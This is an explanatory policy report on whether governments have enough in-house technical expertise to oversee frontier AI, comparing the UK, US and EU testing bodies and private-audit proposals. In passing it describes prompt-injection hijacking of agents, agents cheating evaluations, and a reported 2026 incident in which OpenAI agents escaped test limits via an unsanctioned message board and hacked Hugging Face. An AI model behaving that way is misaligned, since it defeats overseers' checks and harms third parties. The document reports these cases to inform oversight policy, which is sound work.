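# Can governments keep enough in-house technical expertise to oversee frontier AI?

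## What overseeing frontier AI requires and which public bodies do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them. A general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of text, code, images and other data, and can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can browse the web, run programs and take many steps in a row towards a goal without a person watching each one. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers or labs.

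A model's abilities come from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, so even the developer has to test a finished model to learn what it can do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares overseeing AI to regulating car safety, where the US regulator runs cars into walls, analyses and publishes the results, and sets national standards. Unlike a car regulator, which can buy the cars it tests, an AI overseer cannot buy a model that hasn't been released. Even after release, most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, behind safeguards that hide some of their abilities.

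Since 2023, several governments have set up specialist bodies to oversee frontier AI. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre (now called CAISSI, after two name changes) and the European Commission's AI Office. Whether they have enough expertise depends on what the work involves.

### The tasks and the skills they need

Overseers first have to choose what to test. The AI Security Institute studies how far models can help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably systems behave as their makers intend, and whether people could keep control of a system that did not. It also studies whether a model could carry out AI research, copy itself or manipulate people. Specialists in the harms themselves have to draw up such a list. For example, a microbiologist can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would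 help a beginner or merely repeats a textbook, which a software engineer usually cannot do.

Building and running evaluations is engineering work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US centre, described how the centre's staff measured agent hijacking, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker. The staff built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic user files. They also wrote a program that evolves attacks by keeping the more successful ones and varying them, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. This work requires machine-learning engineers, software engineers and a good deal of computing power.

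The same project is also relevant to reading developers' safety claims critically. NIST noted that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model withstands attackers who adapt. A developer could therefore report truthfully that its model had resisted nearly every attack on a fixed list, even though an attacker who changes tactics after each failure could still defeat it. The centre has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations to score higher. Such cheating can make a score misleading until someone reads the record of what the agent did. The reader of a safety report needs to know statistics and experimental design, and probably needs to have run similar tests.

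Investigating incidents requires another set of specialists, in security engineering and digital forensics, who can reconstruct what AI systems did over hundreds of automated steps. These investigators depend on the developer for the logs, and without a duty to report, they may not learn that an incident happened. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK Parliament's science and technology committee, raised the case in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

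The last task is writing and enforcing rules. Lawyers and policy officials do most of this, but they need technical colleagues to specify what a rule such as "test the model adequately" requires, and to help defend a fine against a challenge from a company that knows its own product better than the regulator does. Advising ministers takes a similar ability to translate technical knowledge into policy. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham drew on his conversations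 with the institute when he told Parliament that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. He announced a cabinet committee on AI the same day.

### Employing, buying or relying on the developer

A government can obtain these skills in three ways, and every body that tests frontier models mixes them.

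A government can employ the experts itself. In-house expertise here means technical staff on the public payroll who can do the work or check it themselves. They need not all work for the same agency. CAISI leads a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, so it can call on weapons scientists and biologists it could not afford to hire.

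A government can buy or borrow expertise from outside. The US centre has cooperative agreements with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; the research organisation RAND; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and several universities. Some of these agreements give it access to private benchmarks, which are test questions that developers have not seen. AISI has more than £15 million for research grants. In Brussels, a panel of 60 independent experts will support the AI Office's supervision, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Governments still need their own staff to decide what to commission and to judge the results.

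A government can also rely on what the developer supplies, such as the company's own test results, documentation and engineers' explanations. Governments do this constantly, and often sensibly. Two days before his appearance in Parliament, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Governments can depend on developers for resources as well. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

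Relying on a developer for access is different from relying on its expertise. With developer-provided access, the company lets the government examine a model, its safeguards or its internal records on terms the company helps to set. Nearly all government testing of unreleased models depends on some form of this access, however good the testers are. A government that relies on the developer's expertise is more dependent, because the company also designs the test or interprets the result.

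### What counts as enough

Whether a government has enough expertise is better judged by what its own staff can do without the developer's help than by headcount alone. They need to be able to repeat a key test, spot a misleading claim, and act in time. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could check each of these abilities.

The first test uses a result that a developer relied on in deciding to release a model, such as a finding that the model gives no meaningful help with making a biological weapon. Staff pass if they can rebuild the developer's evaluation or write an equivalent, run it on the same model, and either get the same result or explain the difference. They will still need the company to give them access, but they should be able to understand what they find without help from its engineers.

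The second can be tested with planted errors. An examiner could give staff a batch of safety reports, some with a known flaw, such as a fixed list of attacks, too few trials to support the conclusion, or a model that had been trained on the test questions. The share of flaws that staff catch, and the share of sound reports they wrongly reject, would be better evidence of a testing body's expertise than its organisation chart.

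Acting in time is harder, because the developer's release schedule determines the deadline. A sound finding that arrives a month after release can support a correction, but it is too late to support a delay. Acting in time therefore requires tests that are ready before the model is, staff who can drop other work, and an official with the authority to act on the result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It could have missed a release during that time, even though its researchers were as competent as before.

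The standard also has to apply field by field, since a team may meet it for cyber attacks but not for biology. And it rises as models improve, because tests that challenge today's models will be too easy for later ones. A body that was good enough one year can therefore fall short the next, even if it keeps all its staff.

### AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

The public body with the strongest legal powers over frontier AI has a modest number of people to supervise models, while the body with the largest known technical staff has no legal power to demand anything.

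| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | November 2023 | Announced November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | 24 January 2024 |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Commerce Department, through NIST | European Commission |
| Legal powers over developers | None to compel access | None to compel access; works by agreement | Can demand information and model access, order corrective measures, have models recalled and impose fines |
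| Headcount | More than 100 technical staff | Probably a few dozen | 71 in the two main supervisory units; about 165 reported for the whole office |
| Budget | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Within the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Before and after release, voluntary | Before and after release, under voluntary agreements | On legal demand since 2 August 2026, usually after dialogue |

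The **AI Security Institute (AISI)**, originally the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. In practice, it gets early access to leading models and works with developers on their safeguards. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which matters because large evaluations are expensive to run.

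The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which then housed AISI, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30. The department described the later sums as enough to maintain current operations, though a flat cash budget buys less each year. In the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The annual increase depends on the period this money covers; spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, for instance, it would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. The same Budget created a separate National Agentic Security Unit, with £40 million to monitor rogue AI agents and respond to incidents, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*. Some of the UK's incident work may therefore be done outside AISI, by a second team competing for similar people.

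In July 2026 the government also moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office and divided DSIT's functions among other ministries, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers. Two months later AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from that full-time post to become vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

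**CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. It tests models and writes guidelines, including draft advice on how to run automated evaluations, but it does not license or fine anyone. Its access to models is generous on paper, but it rests on memoranda of understanding with frontier labs and lasts only as long as the companies wish to grant it. NIST says these memoranda provide privileged access before and after release and confidential sharing of results. They also waive the companies' terms of service, so that staff may try to break a model's safeguards without breaching a contract.

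The centre's resources are thin. ABC News reports an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and describes the centre, which has no permanent head, as "tiny". Another figure in circulation, about $15 million, appears to include a one-off loan from a federal technology fund, so $10 million is the better guide to how many permanent staff the centre can employ. NIST's presentation of the centre's work in March 2026 lists projects and partners but no headcount. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for roughly 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The centre could therefore hardly cover its range of subjects without its outside partners and the taskforce of other agencies.

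The European Commission established the **EU AI Office** by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the EU's AI Act came into force. According to the OECD policy database's entry *EU AI Office* (2026), the office is the sole authority supervising providers of general-purpose models across the Union. It also coordinates technical standards, leads the drafting of a code of practice, runs research on AI risks and represents the Commission in international forums.

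The office's enforcement powers over these models date only from 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, it may request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and refusing access can bring a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to keep its formal powers for concerns that these leave unresolved. That choice makes the quality of its staff more important, because the dialogues achieve little unless staff can recognise when a developer's engineers give a plausible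 but inadequate answer.

It is hard to say how many people at the European Commission's AI Office could rerun a developer's test. Reports put its total staff at about 165, but its mandate is so wide that this total is a poor measure of its capacity to oversee models. Politis counts 71 people across the unit for regulation and compliance and the unit that deals with the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawyers and policy officers presumably make up part of the 71, so fewer than that could rerun a test. The office's funding is also hard to compare, because it sits inside one of the Commission's directorates-general and draws on that directorate's resources. Developers' employees, and companies that build on their models, can report concerns directly to the office through separate channels, which gives it one source of information that developers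 do not control.

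## The case for governments testing models with their own staff

Supporters of in-house testing include the founders of AISI, some former US officials, and two Washington think tanks with different politics. They disagree about what the testers are for, but they share an argument with four premises:

1. Developers know much more about their models than the state does, and they have reasons to understate the risks.
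2. A government without experts cannot tell a good outside report from a bad one.
3. Some tests need secret information that ordinary outside testers may not see.
4. Emergencies leave no time to hire.

Supporters of in-house testing conclude that a government needs technical staff who are already on its payroll and run tests themselves. Their premises are mostly sound, but some would justify only a small team that checks other people's work.

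### Why outside information falls short

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science and technology policy, blames competition for much of the gap between what companies and officials know about AI models. Companies hide what their models can do from rivals, which keeps officials from finding out too. It says briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Nobody has the resources to find out, for example, whether the AI systems the US government already runs on its secure networks have weaknesses an attacker could use. The institute wants a government team that can "produce answers the market won't".

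Secrecy would leave officials ignorant even if every developer were honest. The argument that developers also understate risk is based on their incentives, since a finding of serious danger can delay a product or invite regulation. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the UK founded AISI, said in 2023 that developers should not be left to mark their own homework. Developers do publish some unflattering results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that AISI found in their models. But a company has less to gain from hiding a weakness that a government already knows about, so these disclosures are weak evidence of what it would publish if nobody else had looked.

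A duty to disclose would narrow the gap, but someone in government would still have to understand the disclosures. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, which is the set of tools and instructions that testers build around it. The Institute for Progress points out that testers have to try many setups to find out what a model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An official who has never done this work may not notice when the testers behind an outside report have skipped it.

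The European Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified people as even thinner than the office's own small unit. The office therefore has few outsiders to choose from and needs to know which of them are good.

This premise supports a staff large enough to check tests, which could be much smaller than one that runs them all. The Institute for Progress itself would assign few government staff to tests of general ability, because it thinks industry already does these well, though it wants them to run some and review others. Supporters of a larger team can best reply that people lose the skill of checking tests when they stop running them.

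Governments can run some tests that most outside testers cannot, because the tests require classified information. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that "only the federal government can and should comprehensively assess AI systems" for abilities that matter to national security. For instance, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing the correct answer, which is classified. These testers need security clearances, but they don't have to be civil servants. Governments also clear contractors, and private contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

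### What happened in the 2026 emergencies

The argument about emergencies has the most recent evidence. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at cyber attacks than earlier models, the White House set up a taskforce within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. The Institute for Progress calls such episodes "moments of surprise" and notes that people had warned of this one for more than a year.

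A worse case followed in June. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and about a day later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 took 18 days to return. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

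Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, objects that the government had no trusted way to check one company's claim against another's, so that "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". He makes this objection without taking Anthropic's side on the technical question. He calls such reliance on companies' claims the very definition of capture. This reverses the usual worry, which is that an expert agency would come to serve the industry it oversees.

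The episode is weaker evidence for hiring more testers than it first appears. The Commerce Department already had its own testing centre, then called CAISI, with staff whose job is to test safeguards, and it is still unclear whether anyone independent confirmed Amazon's finding before the order went out. Extra staff would have helped only if the department had been required to consult them. Besides expertise, Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with a standard process, emergency powers that fit the size of the problem, and protections against capture.

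### What supporters want the testers to do

AISI's founders wanted a research organisation that could move quickly. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government" in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article attributes AISI's early speed to its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI also started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. The published record suggests that this approach works. OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and, in the same documents, credit CAISI with none, although a centre that reports through classified channels would get less public credit for the same work.

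The Institute for Progress puts more weight on informing policy. For example, it wants officials deciding on export controls to know how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Testing for this purpose doesn't commit the government to any particular rule, which may help the proposal win support from both parties.

The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, wants experts who will help the United States win an AI race. It describes CAISI as a "technical strike team" that would help agencies adopt AI, spot regulations to remove, and oppose foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. The centre would also be a "front door" for companies seeking the government's help. These jobs are in tension with oversight, because if the same few dozen people advise a developer on security, lobby foreign governments for it and test its models, they have reasons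 to stay on good terms with it.

In Brussels, supporters want staff who can enforce a law. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the main bottleneck to building an institution that can judge whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

### The Institute for Progress costing

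The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed estimate of what in-house testing would cost. In 2026 it priced two versions of CAISI. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A fully equipped one, at $84 million, could carry out every task the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI.

The institute starts by estimating the annual cost of a technical employee. It multiplies $195,200, the top salary on the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000. At this rate, CAISI's $10 million a year pays for about 28 people, which is consistent with the America First Policy Institute's count of 20 to 30 full-time staff.

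The institute prices four areas of work for the equipped centre at a total of $52 million. It then adds support staff and 10 per cent for other overheads, followed by 10 per cent for contracting and 8 per cent for computing, both calculated on the cost of staff plus overheads. The table uses the institute's own figures for the four areas of work. The amounts below them are calculated from its percentages and the $84 million total, and the headcounts by dividing the dollar amounts by $350,000.

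| Item | $ million a year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overheads | 6.5 | – |
| Contracting and grants | 7.1 | – |
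| Computing | 5.7 | – |
| **Total** | **84** | **about 185** |

The equipped centre would therefore have about 185 staff, and the limited one about 57 if the same percentages apply. The figure for support staff looks high. The institute says it assumed six to ten technical employees for each support employee, but the $84 million total implies about four. The stated assumption would bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

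Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The institute expects that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the engineers who build them can later run them. The jump in cyber abilities that prompted the costing suggests the tests will need updating sooner, since tests go out of date as models improve. If the 70 builders have to keep building, the centre will need other people to run the tests. Doubling the team that runs them would add about $18 million a year.

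The pay assumption is also optimistic, as the institute partly concedes. It says a flat rate understates the cost of senior technical staff and overstates that of administrators, and that team leaders will need more than the normal scale allows. Paying every technical employee $250,600, which the America First Policy Institute gives as the general federal ceiling, would add up to $19 million. That salary is still about half the median pay it reports for software engineers in the AI industry.

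Computing is the hardest cost to estimate. The $5.7 million has to pay for repeated trials of agents that may work for hours on each task, and the institute says that testers must experiment with many setups. AISI, by comparison, can use large public computing facilities. If CAISI needed four times the computing in the estimate, the cost would rise by $17 million. Developers could fill the gap with free credits, but they would then be funding the tests of their own models.

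With all three changes, the equipped centre would cost roughly $140 million a year. The full cost would be higher, because the institute expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Automation could lower the cost, since AI agents can now do some of the engineering.

The institute also argues that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as the UK does. That figure looks too high. AISI's £66 million budget in 2025/26 was about 0.005 per cent of the UK's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of the roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be around $350 million. The comparison still supports the institute's case, but much less strongly.

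Other supporters have reached similar totals. The America First Policy Institute asks for $50 million to $100 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to write the centre into law, told a hearing in July 2026 that it would probably need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill provided only $20 million, less than the limited centre would cost, and he withdrew an amendment to raise it because he thought nobody could yet know the right amount. The White House's 2027 budget request of $27 million would cover little more than the limited centre.

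### How many staff the EU would need

The closest European equivalent is a recommended headcount. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The whole AI Office already has about that many employees, but most of them do other work.

The relevant starting point is much lower. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number doing the same work in late July at 36. Adding the regulation and compliance unit brings that later total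 to 71, and the posts expected in 2027 would bring it to about 110. Pour Demain's target would then require 50 more people over three years, which is a modest rate of growth if the office can fill the jobs.

Some politicians think that is too slow. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, called for more than 200 staff in the two units by the end of 2025. Only about 30 people were working on the Act when he wrote. He took his number from the staffing promised for the EU's law on online platforms, so it reflects political ambition more than an estimate of the work required.

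*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that METR, which concentrates on the risks from AI agents, employs 30 people. If cyber attacks, biological weapons, safeguards and agents each needed a team of that size, a testing body would have about 120 specialists, not counting lawyers. This estimate is rough because METR also does basic research and some skills serve several subjects. But it suggests that Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff, which has to include lawyers and policy officials, would give the EU fewer testers than the Institute for Progress wants for the United States.

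### A civilian body or the security agencies

People who agree that the state needs its own experts disagree about where to put them. Some favour a civilian body that publishes its findings, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre. Others would rely on security agencies and national laboratories, whose staff already hold clearances.

The US government gave its security agencies a larger role in testing models in June 2026, when an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the government had also told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

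Security agencies have advantages in testing models. Their staff know which attacks foreign governments are attempting, and can compare a model's abilities with methods that no public benchmark contains. National laboratories have weapons scientists who can recognise a dangerous answer. Secrecy is also useful, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same. The Treasury has relevant experience too. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that one Treasury office already shares information on cyber threats with financial firms and coordinates the response to incidents.

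Supporters of a civilian body reply that outsiders cannot correct a secret test. If NIST publishes its method, universities and developers can point out mistakes, and other governments can use the method if it is sound. Hospitals and software companies also need to know what new models can do to their systems, and most of their staff have no security clearance. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending American networks. It may prefer to keep quiet about a weakness it could use.

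Clearances limit recruitment too. They can take many months and normally require citizenship, but the America First Policy Institute says most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. Security agencies may also lack the equipment. In 2025 US Central Command bought 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres were installing the same chips by the tens of thousands.

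The security side's best answer is that a civilian team without classified information may test for the wrong things and then publish false reassurance. The America First Policy Institute tries to meet this objection while keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department. It wants Congress to give the centre a legal mandate and have it send senior officials a quarterly report with a classified annex. The Institute for Progress similarly wants a civilian centre that works with the intelligence agencies and builds weapons tests with other departments. Both plans depend on security agencies choosing to share what they know with a small civilian office that has little power over them.

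The UK has gone further in combining civilian and intelligence work. AISI publishes research and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 it took on a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director, according to Transformer. These links give a civilian institute a route to secret information without giving an intelligence agency control over what it publishes. The American order, by contrast, let the director of the NSA decide when to share the classified assessments with developers, who cannot fix a weakness until they know about it.

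## The case for relying on private auditors and developers' own tests

A government could leave the testing of frontier models to private organisations and supervise them, instead of hiring enough people to do the testing itself. Supporters agree that officials know less than developers, but they doubt that public agencies can hire fast enough to catch up. Some want the government to license or accredit private evaluators, while others would leave testing to the developers, under laws that make them publish their safety practices, report incidents and pay penalties for violations.

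### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) present the most detailed licensing plan in *Regulatory Markets*, which builds on their earlier paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company that the plan would regulate.

They want to solve two problems at once. Legislatures and agencies are too slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements, which they call the technical deficit. Governments often respond by handing the job to industry, but then private companies decide how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Hadfield and Clark call this the democratic deficit. Their solution is for governments to decide what regulation should achieve and for private regulators to work out how:

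1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as private regulators by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. Developers can switch from one to another.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests the developer's systems and monitors them. With the government's authorisation, it can also collect fines.
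5. The government audits the private regulators' results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because every licence holder would have to meet the same standard.

Hadfield and Clark apply the plan to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and when every frontier developer must have a contract with one. Experts at the licensing agency would then examine the applicants. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its testing justified "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to help them produce certain biological toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and make the requirement more specific as they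 saw more of the licensees' work.

The main reason to use private companies is their incentives. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if governments could recruit top engineers, public employees would lack the rewards and support they need to invent new testing technology. Investors could back several approaches and absorb the losses on those that failed. AISI's record of finding weaknesses in developers' models is some evidence against their argument.

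The plan may suit small countries better. A government with hardly any specialists could license a private regulator that already works in larger countries, and benefit from those countries' checks on it. The government would still have the legal right to set different requirements.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and would give private bodies "the vast bulk of the work", from technical standards to monitoring. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more than they can now. If so, a small government team would also be able to do more, which weakens the case for relying on private bodies.

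### Verification organisations, a clearinghouse and a FINRA for AI

Later designs keep the licensed tester but change who has to use one and who pays. Among these, the independent verification organisation has made the most progress in US state legislatures. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government sets safety goals and authorises several expert bodies, which write technical criteria and certify companies that meet them. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea, would let developers decide whether to seek certification. A developer that expected to fail could therefore choose not to apply, unless customers, insurers or courts came to expect a certificate.

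In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations, and in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for them from 1 January 2027. They will have to show expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A second law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives,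 *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would license verification organisations nationally.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to keep auditors independent of the developers they examine. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee, and assign them to developers. The federation objects that safety claims now depend entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This overlooks testing by AISI and CAISI, but it is a fair description of most private testing.

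The federation also prefers private auditors because it thinks neutral technical work is safer outside federal agencies. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made the agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted to protect a favoured company could put pressure on the officials who accredit and assign the auditors.

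*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July 2026 a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by US brokerage firms, that polices those firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the new body's money too, so that it can attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. Independent technical experts would sit on its board.

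Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would initially consult developers when designing the tests. Hassabis says it should later write its own and keep them secret from developers.

Under this plan, the standards body would employ many of the testers that supporters of in-house expertise want the government to hire. The government would keep some specialists at federal agencies and the national laboratories to help with national security tests. It would also need people to supervise the new body, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

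The proposal quickly reached the White House. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan based on FINRA and that the Treasury secretary had been involved in developing it, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Other developers wanted something stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

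### Leaving the tests to developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require much less of the state. Both leave testing to the developer and focus on what it must disclose. According to DLA Piper (2026), covered developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework documenting how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports, and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

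SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws need fewer specialists because officials only have to check whether a company did what its framework promised and reported incidents on time, which is easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. State attorneys general, who enforce both laws, already investigate broken promises by companies in other industries. Outside researchers can criticise a published framework at no cost to the state, and employees can reveal that their company is ignoring it. Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 lets covered employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for speaking up.

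Disclosure also uses the developer's own knowledge. A company that must publicly explain its safety measures, and can be fined for ignoring them, has a reason to assign its engineers to them.

But a company can faithfully follow a weak framework. If the framework calls for an easy test of biological risk, passing it is no evidence that the model is safe, and it takes a specialist to notice that the test is too easy. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer detects it.

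The penalties are also low. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent or more under the EU's AI Act. Victims cannot sue under the New York law because only the attorney general can enforce it. Disclosure can replace public testers only if the threat of liability makes companies careful, and a fine of this size is unlikely to influence the release of a major model.

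### The audits that developers must or have promised to commission

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law has similar disclosure duties, but developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

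Under the safeguards summarised by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the audit must be published within 30 days, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the results.

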